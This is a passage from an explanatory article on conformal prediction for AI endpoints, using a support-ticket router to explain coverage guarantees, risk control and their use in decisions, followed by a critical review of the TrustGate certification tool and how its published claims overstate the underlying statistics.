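0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.24, 0.30, 0.37, 0.46, 0.58, **0.72**, 0.91

The endpoint then returns every queue that scores 0.72 or less, which means every queue with a probability of at least 0.28. If a customer complains about a double charge and the model gives billing 0.55 and refunds 0.31, the set contains both. If a customer plainly reports a crash and the model gives technical faults 0.97, the set contains only that queue. A muddled ticket may get an empty set if no queue reaches 0.28. An empty set always counts as a miss, but the company can use it as a signal to send the ticket to a person.

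The method also works for numerical predictions. If a model predicts how many hours a ticket will take to resolve, the score can be the size of its error. When the 18th smallest of 19 errors is six hours, the prediction set is the model's estimate plus or minus six hours.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof takes only a few lines, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out. Put the score of the new ticket's right queue together with the 19 calibration scores, and assume that no two are equal. If the 20 tickets are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The prediction set contains the right queue whenever the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens if the new score is among the 18 smallest of the 20, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.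 For any n large enough to give a threshold,

P(the set contains the right answer) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

When no scores are tied, rounding up raises the coverage above the target by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can raise it further but cannot lower it.

The argument holds regardless of how good the model is or whether its probabilities are meaningful, but it requires the company to choose the model, the prompt and the score before looking at the calibration tickets. If staff had adjusted the prompt to get good results on those 19 tickets, the calibration scores would tend to be lower than the scores of new tickets, and the ranks would no longer be equally likely. The method is called "split" because it keeps the calibration data separate from the data used to build the model.

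With too few calibration tickets, the guarantee still holds but is useless. For 90% coverage with eight tickets, step 2 requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and returns every queue. Avoiding this takes at least 9 tickets for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

### Coverage without accuracy

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a procedure that ignores the request. It returns every possible answer 90% of the time and no answers the rest of the time, so its coverage is exactly 90%. For the ticket company, it would produce useless lists containing 7.2 queues on average.

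The information is therefore in the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend plotting a histogram of set sizes. A large average size suggests a poor model or a poor score. A wide spread is usually good because it suggests that the method separates easy requests from hard ones, but the evaluator still has to check that the hard requests get the larger sets.

The company should also compare the target with the accuracy it already has. Its endpoint's single answers are right on about 94% of tickets, so a 90% target would be too low. On at least 4% of tickets, the model's first choice would be right but missing from the set, and the set would be empty because the first choice has the lowest score. A target of 99% makes more sense for this endpoint. With the company's 1,000 labelled tickets, the threshold would be the 991st smallest score, and the company would need to check how many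 lists are short enough to use.

That depends largely on the choice of score, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the most important decision in applying the method. Using 1 minus the probability of the right answer gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard kinds of request too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets, an alternative, add up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to and including the right one. If the double charge belongs in refunds, the score is 0.55 + 0.31 = 0.86. For a new ticket, the method adds queues in the same order until their total probability reaches the threshold. A ticket whose probability is spread over many queues therefore gets a longer list instead of an empty one.

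### Coverage for groups and for single tickets

The guarantee applies to the average over all tickets, so statisticians call it marginal coverage. Endpoint A, which fails only on Spanish tickets, would meet a 90% target with lists of one queue each, even though coverage would be 0% for the one customer in ten who writes in Spanish and 100% for everyone else. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a likely range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

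Patients would prefer conditional coverage, which means 95% coverage for every combination of age, symptoms and history. But no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution of the data when the inputs vary continuously. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it with a thought experiment, which works as follows for 90% coverage.

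A method that guarantees 90% conditional coverage under every data distribution is no more informative than one that returns every possible answer nine times in ten. For any input x and answer y, however absurd, we can construct a second distribution identical to the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, a request is x and its right answer is y. Under that distribution, y is almost always the right answer to x, because x would otherwise almost never occur. The method must therefore include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of n examples has at most an nε chance of containing the added pair, and ε can be as small as we like, so the method must include y at least 90% of the time under the real distribution too. The same argument applies to every x and y.

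Much the same argument applies to ticket text. It does not vary continuously, but almost every ticket has wording the company has never seen before.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of requests, whatever defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all requests, and even if all of them fell in the same tenth, they would be only 5% of that group. The prediction sets become much wider, but Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method that meets the requirement can make them narrower on average.

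The problem is manageable if the company names the groups in advance. It can then set the threshold for Spanish tickets using only the scores of Spanish tickets. These tickets are exchangeable, so the proof works within the group. The company has about 100 of them in its sample, and using the 91st smallest score as the threshold gives 90% coverage for Spanish tickets, whatever happens to the other tickets. For 99% coverage, it would have to use the largest of the 100 scores.

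A similar adjustment makes the coverage guarantee hold separately for each correct answer. To decide whether "stolen account" belongs in a ticket's set, the method compares its score only with those of calibration tickets that were about stolen accounts. The company has about five of these, fewer than the nine it needs for 90% coverage. The threshold for "stolen account" is therefore infinite, so the label appears in every set. The guarantee holds, but staff learn nothing about stolen accounts from the sets until the company labels more of those tickets.

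This protection does not extend to groups that nobody has identified. If the endpoint handles sarcastic complaints badly and the company never labels tickets for sarcasm, setting a separate threshold for each language will not reveal the problem.

### The luck of the calibration set

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. The company has only one, and if it happens to contain unusually easy tickets, the threshold will be too low for every ticket that follows. For independent examples and continuous scores, the coverage that results from a given calibration set is itself a random number with a known distribution:

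coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down

Coverage varies with the calibration set and follows a Beta distribution, which describes a quantity between 0 and 1. This distribution does not depend on the model or on how the data are distributed, because the method uses only the ranks of the scores. With α = 0.1, a calibration set of 100 examples gives Beta(91, 10) and one of 1,000 gives Beta(901, 100).

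| Calibration examples | Average coverage | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Share of calibration sets with coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90.0% | 77.4% to 98.1% | 42% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 84.8% to 94.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.4% to 91.5% | 48% |

Nearly half of all calibration sets give less coverage than the target, whatever their size, though the shortfall is smaller with a larger set. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail determines how often a company gets a set with coverage well below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes.

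A company that wants assurance about its own threshold can choose a slightly higher one. With 1,000 calibration tickets, taking the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. This is equivalent to the exact binomial bound, because 84 scores lie above the threshold and 84 failures in 1,000 trials give an upper limit on the failure rate of just under 10%. This assurance requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable as the marginal guarantee requires.

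The stronger, high-confidence version of the guarantee matters most when someone tries several values of α and keeps the best. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) adjust α to make human experts as accurate as possible when using prediction sets. They use the high-confidence version because a guarantee that holds only on average is not enough for that search.

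Without conformal prediction, one might simply take the 90th smallest of 100 calibration scores as the threshold for 90% coverage. Cherian, in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, calculates the average coverage of this approach, which here is 89.1%. The conformal threshold, the 91st smallest score, gives 90.1%. This one-point improvement is small compared with the variation in coverage between calibration sets, which has a standard deviation of three points. Cherian concludes that most of the benefit comes from choosing a good score and setting aside fresh data, and that the conformal correction matters most for extreme targets and small samples. With 100 examples and a 99% target, for instance, the 99th smallest score misses 2% of the time on average, twice the intended rate, while the conformal threshold misses 1%.

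### Guarantees about other kinds of loss

Coverage counts every miss equally, but a deleted ticket costs far more than a misplaced one. Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss that can only fall as some setting λ rises. The company picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration ticket i and B is the largest loss a ticket can cause. The B takes the place of the next ticket's loss, which nobody knows yet. If the calibration tickets and the next one are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next ticket is at most the target. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes split conformal prediction.

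Suppose the endpoint deletes a ticket as spam only when its probability of being spam exceeds λ. Raising λ can only reduce the number of deletions. If a wrongly deleted ticket never costs more than $500 and the company wants to lose at most 10 cents per ticket on average, then 500/(n + 1) must be at most 0.10, so the company needs at least 4,999 labelled tickets, even if the endpoint wrongly deletes none of them. The binomial bound required about 15,000 tickets with no wrong deletions for the same limit. Its guarantee is stronger because it holds at 95% confidence for the company's own sample, while the risk control guarantee holds on average over all the samples the company might have drawn.

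Some losses can both rise and fall as λ increases. Learn then Test, another method that Angelopoulos and Bates cover, handles these by testing each candidate setting separately. For each one, it calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the failure rate were above the target. It keeps only the settings for which this probability is very small, after correcting for the number of settings tested.

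Suppose the endpoint answers selectively, sorting a ticket only when its confidence is at least λ and handing the rest to a person. The company wants at most 2% of the sorted tickets to be wrong. Raising λ removes right answers as well as wrong ones, so the error rate among the remaining tickets could rise or fall. The company tries ten values of λ and allows a 0.5% risk of false approval for each, which keeps the total risk to 5%.

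At λ = 0.8, the endpoint sorts 900 of the 1,000 tickets and gets 12 wrong, an error rate of 1.3%. But an endpoint with a true error rate of 2% would do at least this well about 9% of the time, so the setting fails the test. At λ = 0.9, it sorts 800 and gets four wrong. An endpoint with a true rate of 2% would do at least that well less than 0.1% of the time, so this setting passes. The company can let the endpoint sort four fifths of its tickets and be 95% confident that no more than 2% of those end up in the wrong queue.

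This only works if the endpoint's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example, the 200 tickets that go to a person include 56 of the 60 errors. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were poor at identifying their own failures. If the endpoint's confidence scores were as poor, the error rate might stay near 6% at every setting. No setting would then pass the test, which would keep the company from approving a bad rule but leave it without a good one.

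If a system acts without human review whenever a prediction set contains a single queue, those single answers can be right less often than the advertised coverage rate. A reader made this point in a comment on a blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman. Suppose that out of 1,000 tickets, 800 get a single queue and 200 get all eight. The 200 long lists always contain the right queue, so 90% coverage overall requires only 700 of the 800 single answers to be right, which is 87.5%.

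### Longer answers and agents

A language model that writes a paragraph has no short list of possible answers. Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024, removes doubtful claims from the paragraph until the rest are correct at the chosen rate.

Suppose the ticket company also wants a model to draft replies. It breaks each draft into claims and gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. One draft claims that the refund went out on Monday (0.9), it takes five days to arrive (0.7) and the bank charges no fee (0.4). Staff check the claims and find that only the last is false. A draft's score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, which here is 0.4. Removing every claim at or below that score leaves only true claims. With 19 checked drafts and a 90% target, the threshold is again the 18th smallest score. The system removes every claim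 at or below the threshold from new drafts. By the same argument about ranks, at least 90% of the resulting replies will contain no false claim.

An empty reply contains no false claims, so the share of claims that survive is needed to show how informative the replies are, just as set size is for prediction sets. Calibration is laborious because someone has to check every claim. The guarantee applies to whole replies, so if drafts typically contain ten claims, a single false one makes a draft fail. Meeting a demanding target may then mean removing most of the true claims along with the false ones.

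Summaries have the opposite problem, because they can leave out something important. Cresswell (2025), in *Conformal Prediction*, a talk on his work at Layer 6 AI, describes a method that builds a summary by copying sentences from the document, so it cannot invent facts. A language model rates each sentence's importance, and people mark which sentences matter. In one medical example, the sentences on the patient's cough and pneumonia matter and are rated 0.7 and 0.9, while a remark about blue socks is rated 0.1. The document's score is 0.7, the lowest rating of any sentence that matters. The method uses many such scores to set a threshold so that the chosen share of summaries keep every important sentence. A doctor and an administrator can each mark their own calibration documents, since one may care about diagnoses and the other about costs. This guarantee also has a trivial solution, which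 is to keep the entire document.

Cresswell also describes work on AI agents that fail at long tasks, such as buying a particular pair of shoes online. Early attempts to identify the exact step that caused the failure were right only about 9% of the time. His team instead returns a run of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error at a chosen rate. This has narrowed the search to 20–30% of the steps, so an engineer would have to read 10 to 15 steps of a 50-step attempt.

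For endpoints that return only text, Mouzouni tested five language models on five benchmarks with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was at least 94.9% in all fifteen main combinations of model and benchmark, excluding questions for which the model never produced an acceptable answer.

### Whether the sets help people decide

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that any of these guarantees help much with decisions. Hullman (2024) summarizes his argument in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* Recht argues that people need a guarantee about the case in front of them, which marginal coverage does not give. Their decisions may also change the data, so that future cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. And if they can correct a bad decision later, he thinks a single prediction is nearly as good as a set.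 He also complains that researchers care more about coverage than about the width of their sets, since they can claim 95% coverage from two data points. With split conformal prediction, a 95% set based on two data points would contain every possible answer.

The argument about correcting mistakes fits some of the ticket company's errors better than others. Staff can move a misplaced ticket in seconds, so a list of likely queues may add little to the model's first choice, but they cannot easily recover a ticket the endpoint has deleted. Hullman accepts most of Recht's points but not his conclusion. She writes that no method captures all the uncertainty in a prediction, so the value of a prediction set depends on how people use it and what they would have used instead. A hurried doctor shown three possible skin conditions may consider one that a single prediction would have left out. Hullman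 also notes that Recht seems to overlook partial remedies for uneven coverage, such as calibrating separately for each label.

In later work, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. A prediction set does not show which of its members is more likely, so it is unclear how best to act on it. Suppose a set contains "spam" and "stolen account", and wrongly deleting a ticket costs $500. The set is the same whether the chance of a stolen account is 40% or one in 10,000. Nobody should delete the ticket at 40%, but at one in 10,000 deletion costs 5 cents on average, which is less than paying someone $1 to check. Users may also misread the 90% as the chance that this particular set is right. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (Hullman, 2024) identifies this mistake in papers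 on medical uses.

Two theoretical papers address how to act on a prediction set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that prediction sets are the best form of information for people who want to optimize their value at risk, the result they can count on in, say, 90% of cases. People who want the best average result may be better served by probabilities. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, assume that the decision-maker wants to limit the expected loss in the worst situation the coverage guarantee allows. Their rule weighs the worst loss inside the set against a penalty for possible losses outside it.

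The same reasoning shows how much coverage the company would need before deleting a ticket whose set contains only "spam". Assume that the coverage rate applies to such tickets, which marginal coverage does not ensure. At 90% coverage, deleting the ticket could cost as much as 10% × $500 = $50 on average, so paying $1 for a check is better. Deletion becomes cheaper only when coverage exceeds 99.8%, so a 90% guarantee is of no use for this decision, even if it holds.

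*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized controlled trial of whether conformal prediction sets help people. Participants recognized objects in photographs, identified emotions in short online comments or classified names in Wikipedia text. They had either no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal prediction set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. There was no consistent effect on speed.

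The trial is good evidence that prediction sets can help people. Both kinds of set had the same coverage, so the advantage of conformal sets must come from something else, most likely that their size shows people how uncertain the model's prediction is. The trial therefore does not show that the guarantee itself helps people, and it does not resolve Recht's complaint that the guarantee is only an average. The benefit also depends on the model's accuracy. Cresswell reports that people given conformal sets from an inaccurate model could do worse than people with no help.

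A further experiment by Cresswell and his colleagues found that calibrating each group separately can make the benefit of prediction sets less equal between groups. Participants again had either no help or one of two kinds of set, with coverage guaranteed overall or equalized between groups defined by age or gender. Sets with only overall coverage improved people's accuracy more for some groups than for others in two of the three tasks. Sets with equal coverage made this disparity much greater in all three. Raising coverage for a group whose cases are harder to predict requires larger sets, and larger sets help people less. The results suggest that sets of equal size would be fairer. If the ticket company set a separate threshold for Spanish tickets, it could deliver the promised coverage for them, but with sets too large to help the staff much.

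## A worked case: certifying an endpoint by repeated questions

TrustGate, an open-source program from the company Cohorte, applies conformal prediction to endpoints that return only text. It sends each question to the endpoint several times, compares the answers with an answer key or a reviewer's choices, and prints one percentage, the reliability level. A company can set its release process to stop if the level is too low. Cohorte's launch post, *How We Certify AI Reliability With One Number*, describes the level as backed by "a formal statistical guarantee."

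The method comes from Mouzouni, a researcher at Cohorte and the Open Institute of Technology, who published the paper in February 2026 and later revised it. The revision corrects several claims that Cohorte's pages repeat. The basic approach is attractive because it requires only the ability to send requests, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. It also tests the whole configuration, including the prompt and the tools.

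### From ten answers to a ranked list

The endpoint answers each question K times, usually ten. The program merges equivalent answers before counting them, since "42", "42.0" and "forty-two" are the same answer to a sum. Ordinary software can do this for numbers, multiple-choice letters and code, but free text needs a measure of similarity or a second language model. In a film-recommendation test, merging reduced the average prediction set from 1.81 answers to 1.10, because the set no longer listed different ways of writing the same answer separately.

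The program then ranks the merged answers by frequency and breaks ties at random. If the ticket endpoint returns "billing" seven times and "refunds" three times, "billing" is the top answer.

Asking repeatedly helps only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Let p be the probability of the right answer on one run, and q the probability of the most likely wrong answer. With enough runs, the right answer will almost always come first if p > q. If p < q, the wrong answer will, and more runs only make it look more certain. When p is above 1/2,

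P(the top answer is wrong) ≤ e^(−2K(p − 1/2)²)

For p = 0.7, this formula requires 58 runs to bring the chance of a wrong top answer down to 1%. With ten runs, it gives an upper bound of 45%, but an exact binomial calculation puts the chance at 15% at most.

In practice the gain was small. When Mouzouni increased the number of runs from one to 20, the error rate of GPT-4.1's top answers fell from 6.4% to 4.6% on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, it fell from 21.2% to 20.0%. Most of the MMLU errors were evidently ones the model made repeatedly, which voting cannot remove.

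### The threshold and the flag

For each calibration question, the program records the rank of the first acceptable answer, which is 1 if the top answer is acceptable. Split conformal prediction uses these ranks as scores and picks one of them as the threshold, M. For each new question, the endpoint returns its M most frequent answers.

Sometimes the right answer doesn't come up in any of the ten runs, so a list of the observed answers can't contain it. Mouzouni therefore adds an entry meaning "none of these" to the end of every ranking. If the right answer to a calibration question never came up, the program records the rank of this entry instead. When the entry falls within the first M places for a new question, it signals that the right answer may be missing.

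Mouzouni gives the example of a multiple-choice question that the system answers with B seven times and C three times. The ranking is B, C, "none of these". The set contains B and C if M is 2, and also the "none of these" flag if M is 3. If all ten answers are B, the ranking is B, "none of these". With M = 2, the set then contains B and the flag, so the unanimous answer gets a warning that the divided one did not.

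The "coverage-or-abstain" guarantee follows from the usual conformal argument about ranks. If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, then with probability at least 1 − α (the coverage target) the set either contains an acceptable answer or carries the flag. The probability of a silent miss, where the set has no acceptable answer and no flag, is therefore at most α. Like ordinary coverage, this guarantee holds on average over questions and calibration sets.

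### Results on five benchmarks

Mouzouni tested GPT-4.1, its smaller versions mini and nano, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 24B. These models are no longer current, so the results are useful mainly for what they show about the method. The experiments used ten runs per question and a coverage target of 90% (α = 0.1). Mouzouni calibrated on up to 500 questions from each benchmark and tested on about as many others.

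The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, the only one of the five models that Mouzouni ran on every benchmark. Raw coverage is the share of test questions for which the set contained an acceptable answer, with no credit for the flag.

| Benchmark | M | Top answer right | Raw coverage | Coverage-or-abstain | Sets with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 2 | 64.6% | 70.7% | 96.3% | 72.0% |
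| BigBench (film recommendations) | 2 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 2 | 79.8% | 83.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0% |

The last two HumanEval figures come from a rerun of the model's code, in which raw coverage was 72.0%.

Raw coverage missed the 90% target on three benchmarks because GPT-4.1 could not solve enough of the questions. On HumanEval, it failed all 20 attempts at 26.8% of the problems, so no list of its answers could have covered more than 73.2%. The guarantee still held on these benchmarks because a flagged set counts as a success when the right answer never appeared. In all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, silent misses affected at most 7.6% of questions, within the permitted 10%.

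However, the flag is little help in judging whether a particular set contains the right answer. When M is 2, it appears whenever the model gives the same answer all ten times, as it did on 443 of the 500 MMLU test questions. The figures in the table imply that the unanimous answer was right on 372 of them, or 84%. The other 57 questions had two-answer sets with no flag, and 47 of those sets, or 82%, contained the right answer.

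Disagreement between runs was more informative than the flag. On the 57 questions where runs disagreed, the top answer was right only about 27 times. Sending these questions to a person would have meant checking 11% of the questions and would have caught about 30 of the model's 101 wrong top answers. It would have missed the other 71, because the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Mouzouni acknowledges that the flag is crude and that a finer one would need a different score.

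The flag does expose one kind of failure. Mouzouni also tried two standard conformal scores, using an answer's frequency in the ten runs in place of a probability. On MMLU, both thresholds rose to their maximum, and the score calculation counted every question as covered. But the sets contained a right answer for only 72% to 84% of questions, depending on the model, and these methods had no flag to warn of the shortfall.

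### What the reliability level measures

The reliability level does not depend on the flag or on any answer below the top one:

reliability level = (number of calibration questions with a right top answer) / (n + 1)

The level is the accuracy of the top answer on the n calibration questions, but with a denominator of n + 1 instead of n. GPT-4.1's level on GSM8K is 474/501, or 94.6%, while its ordinary accuracy is 474/500, or 94.8%. Taking a majority vote over ten runs and counting the correct answers gives nearly the same number. Across the fifteen combinations, the level ranges from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA.

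If an endpoint gets 50 out of 50 calibration questions right, its level is 50/51, or 98.0%. But an endpoint whose top answer is right 95% of the time has a 7.7% chance of a perfect score on 50 questions. For a perfect score, the exact binomial method gives a 95% lower bound of only 94.2%.

The February version of the paper described the reliability level as a lower bound on the accuracy of the top answer, citing the conformal guarantee. That guarantee requires someone to choose α before looking at the calibration results. But the reliability level is calculated from those results, as the highest target for which the top answer alone would be enough. On average, the level is slightly below the true accuracy, but in any one test it can easily be above it. If an endpoint's top answer is right 94% of the time, a test with 500 calibration questions gives a level above 94% about 47% of the time.

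In Mouzouni's own tests, for example, GPT-4.1 has a level of 83.4% on MMLU, but its top answer was right on 79.8% of the test questions. On HumanEval the figures are 69.9% and 64.6%. Differences of this size are unsurprising with so few questions. The revised paper treats the level as an estimate and also gives the exact lower bound, which is 80.6% for MMLU and 61.4% for HumanEval.

Cohorte's pages make stronger claims. The documentation, Cohorte's *TrustGate*, says the GSM8K result means that the top answer is correct for "at least 94.6% of questions", although the lower bound for that result is 92.9%. It interprets a level of 98.0% the same way elsewhere. The download page, Cohorte's *theaios-trustgate*, calls the result "a mathematical proof", but the proof concerns coverage-or-abstain at a target chosen in advance.

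The difference matters when a company uses the level to decide whether to release. The download page includes a script that blocks a release if the level is below 90%. With 50 calibration questions, 46 right answers are enough to pass, since 46/51 is 90.2%. An endpoint whose top answer is right only 85% of the time would pass about 11% of the time. If the company required the 95% lower bound to be at least 90%, the endpoint would need at least 49 right answers out of 50.

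That stricter rule would also reject many good endpoints. One that is right 95% of the time would get 49 or 50 questions right in only 28% of tests. With 500 questions, the same endpoint would need at least 462 right answers, which it would almost always get.

Cohorte advises that 50 questions are reasonable for an initial assessment and 100 are good for most production uses. It also says the "coverage gap" is at most 1/(n + 1), or 2% with 50 questions. This formula limits how far average coverage can exceed the target, but it applies only when scores have no ties. Ranks have many ties, and on GSM8K coverage exceeded the target by 5.6 percentage points, when the formula would allow only 0.2. The formula also does not limit how far coverage can fall below the target because of an unlucky calibration set.

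TrustGate can also attach the reliability level to an endpoint's answers in live use. Its cheaper mode sends each request once and returns the answer with the level. The level describes the most frequent of ten answers, but the user receives only a single answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's single answers were right 93.6% of the time. Every answer gets the same level, however hard the question. The example on the download page attaches 0.946 to a question about medical treatment. The other mode sends each request several times and returns a prediction set and the share of runs that agreed, so the user can at least see when the answers differed.

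### When a language model marks the answers

Calibration requires deciding which answers are acceptable. TrustGate can use an answer key, a reviewer's choices or an LLM judge for this. Mouzouni measured how well an LLM judge did on a related task. GPT-4.1 received each system's first answer to a question, without an answer key, and approved or rejected it in a single call.

| Answers from | Benchmark | Answers that were right | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
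|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 93.6% | 98.6% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | HumanEval | 64.6% | 91.5% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU | 78.8% | 96.2% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | BigBench | 75.2% | 73.6% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MMLU | 69.4% | 85.8% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MMLU | 78.6% | 90.0% | 62% |
| Mistral Small | MMLU | 72.2% | 83.4% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MMLU | 66.6% | 76.6% | 38% |

The judge approved most of GPT-4.1's wrong answers on every benchmark, though the GSM8K figure is imprecise because only 32 answers were wrong. On HumanEval the judge could not run the code, so it accepted programs that looked plausible but failed their tests. It caught more of GPT-4.1-nano's mistakes, perhaps because the smaller model missed questions that GPT-4.1 could answer.

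On BigBench, the approval rate happened to be close to the true accuracy, but the judge approved a larger share of the wrong answers (24 of 31, or 77%) than of the right ones (68 of 94, or 72%). The method that Feng and colleagues use to correct for a judge's errors works only if the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, which this judge did not do. Taking a majority vote over as many as 20 judgments did not help, changing the approval rate only from 73.6% to 72.8%.

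The February version treated these approval rates as accuracies and concluded that the judge did better than conformal prediction on MMLU and GSM8K. The revised paper drops the comparison because the share of answers a judge approves and the share of sets that contain a right answer measure different things.

Errors in the calibration labels carry over into the certificate. On HumanEval, the judge approved 75 of the 82 first answers in the test half. If those verdicts were used as calibration labels, they would give a level of 75/83, or 90.4%, and the endpoint would pass a 90% requirement even though only 64.6% of its programs worked. TrustGate's automatic judge has a different task, picking the correct answer from a ranked list, so its error rates may differ. Cohorte describes automatic judging as faster but less rigorous than human review.

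The highest level in the study, 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, has the same weakness, because GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, including its own, without an answer key. The highest level with independent labels is 96.0%, for GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K.

A company with a reliable answer key may still depend on a language model, because the instructions on the download page tell users to supply a small one to merge equivalent answers and match them to the key. Mouzouni recommends using ordinary code for these steps wherever possible. If the model wrongly matches an answer to the key, the program counts an error as a success.

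### The cost of a certificate

Asking every question ten times costs ten times as much as asking it once. To reduce the cost, TrustGate can stop asking when the ranking looks settled. Both the February version and the launch post claim this halves the number of requests. For 120 questions at ten runs each, the post shows an estimate of 600 requests and $0.53.

In the revised paper, the stopping rule with a statistical guarantee never stopped before its maximum of 20 runs. A simpler rule without a guarantee used between 9.9 and 10.5 runs per question for GPT-4.1, so it saved nothing over always asking ten times. The claimed 50% saving presumably comes from comparing ten runs with the maximum of 20. A buyer should expect to make the full 1,200 requests, which cost $1.06 according to the post.

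Even at twice the advertised price, the requests cost very little. Labelling takes more effort, although Cohorte estimates that an expert can review 50 items in ten minutes. The revised paper suggests labelling a few hundred questions from the company's own field. At Cohorte's rate, 300 would take an hour. Long programs or legal answers would take much longer to check.

### Which questions the certificate covers

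The guarantee applies to questions exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Cohorte suggests using requests from the endpoint's own logs, questions written by a language model, or built-in benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. Mouzouni warns that a level calculated from MMLU questions does not apply to a company's own users without recalibration on their requests.

A certificate can still be valid for a benchmark the model saw during training, because the model has the same advantage on the calibration and test halves, so the two remain exchangeable. But the certificate may exaggerate how well the endpoint will do on unseen requests. Questions written by a language model avoid some of this problem, but the certificate then covers only the kind of questions that model writes. Logs are the best source, as Cohorte says, provided the company samples them at random and labels everything it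 draws.

The certificate also applies to only one configuration. Mouzouni ran GPT-5 mini without extended thinking and with a limit of 512 tokens per reply, and it did worse than the older GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks. With more tokens for reasoning, the same model's certified levels might have been quite different.

Cohorte also recommends certifying the parts of a complex system separately, for example a document search at 94%, a step that orders the results at 91% and a step that writes the answer at 87%. This helps engineers find the weakest part, but it doesn't certify the endpoint. Suppose these are the true success rates in live use, and the final answer is right whenever all three parts succeed. The parts could fail on different requests, and the failures would then add up to 28%, so the three rates guarantee only 72% success. The launch post recommends testing the complete endpoint,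 which gives a much more useful figure.

### TrustGate and the ticket endpoint

The ticket company's 1,000 labelled tickets are suitable questions because they are a random sample of live traffic. The answers are easy to merge because each is the name of a queue. Suppose the company runs every ticket ten times and the most common answer is right for 945 of them. The reliability level is 945/1,001, or 94.4%, and the 95% lower bound is 93.2%. These figures apply only if the endpoint will also take a vote over ten runs in service. If it will answer each ticket once, the relevant result is the original 940 correct answers, which has a lower bound of 92.6%.

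With a coverage target of 90%, M is the 901st smallest rank, which is 1. The endpoint returns the top queue without a flag, as a plain majority vote would. With a target of 95%, M is the 951st smallest rank, which is at least 2 because only 945 tickets have a rank of 1. The endpoint then flags every ticket on which all ten runs agreed, including routine ones it sorts correctly, so staff would soon learn to ignore the flag.

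The company could also use the same runs to route tickets, sending those with divided answers to a person and letting the endpoint sort the rest. It would need to check how many errors remain among the unanimous tickets, using a limit on the failure rate as it did when choosing a confidence threshold. The rule would also require ten requests for every ticket in service.

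## When the requests or the endpoint change

The 7.4% limit on the ticket endpoint's failure rate, its prediction sets and its TrustGate level all depend on 1,000 tickets from one period and one configuration. They apply to next month's tickets only if those tickets come from the same distribution and go to the same system. The company controls neither condition, because its customers decide what to write about and the model's provider decides what runs at the endpoint.

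### Changes in the requests

Suppose the company launches a new product, and a month later a fifth of all tickets concern it. The endpoint still sorts 94% of the other tickets correctly but only 60% of these. Its overall accuracy is now

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 60% = 87.2%

The failure rate has risen from 6% to 12.8%, far above the 7.4% limit. At 1,000 tickets a day, that means 68 more missorted tickets daily. The company calculated the limit correctly, but for a mix of tickets it no longer receives.

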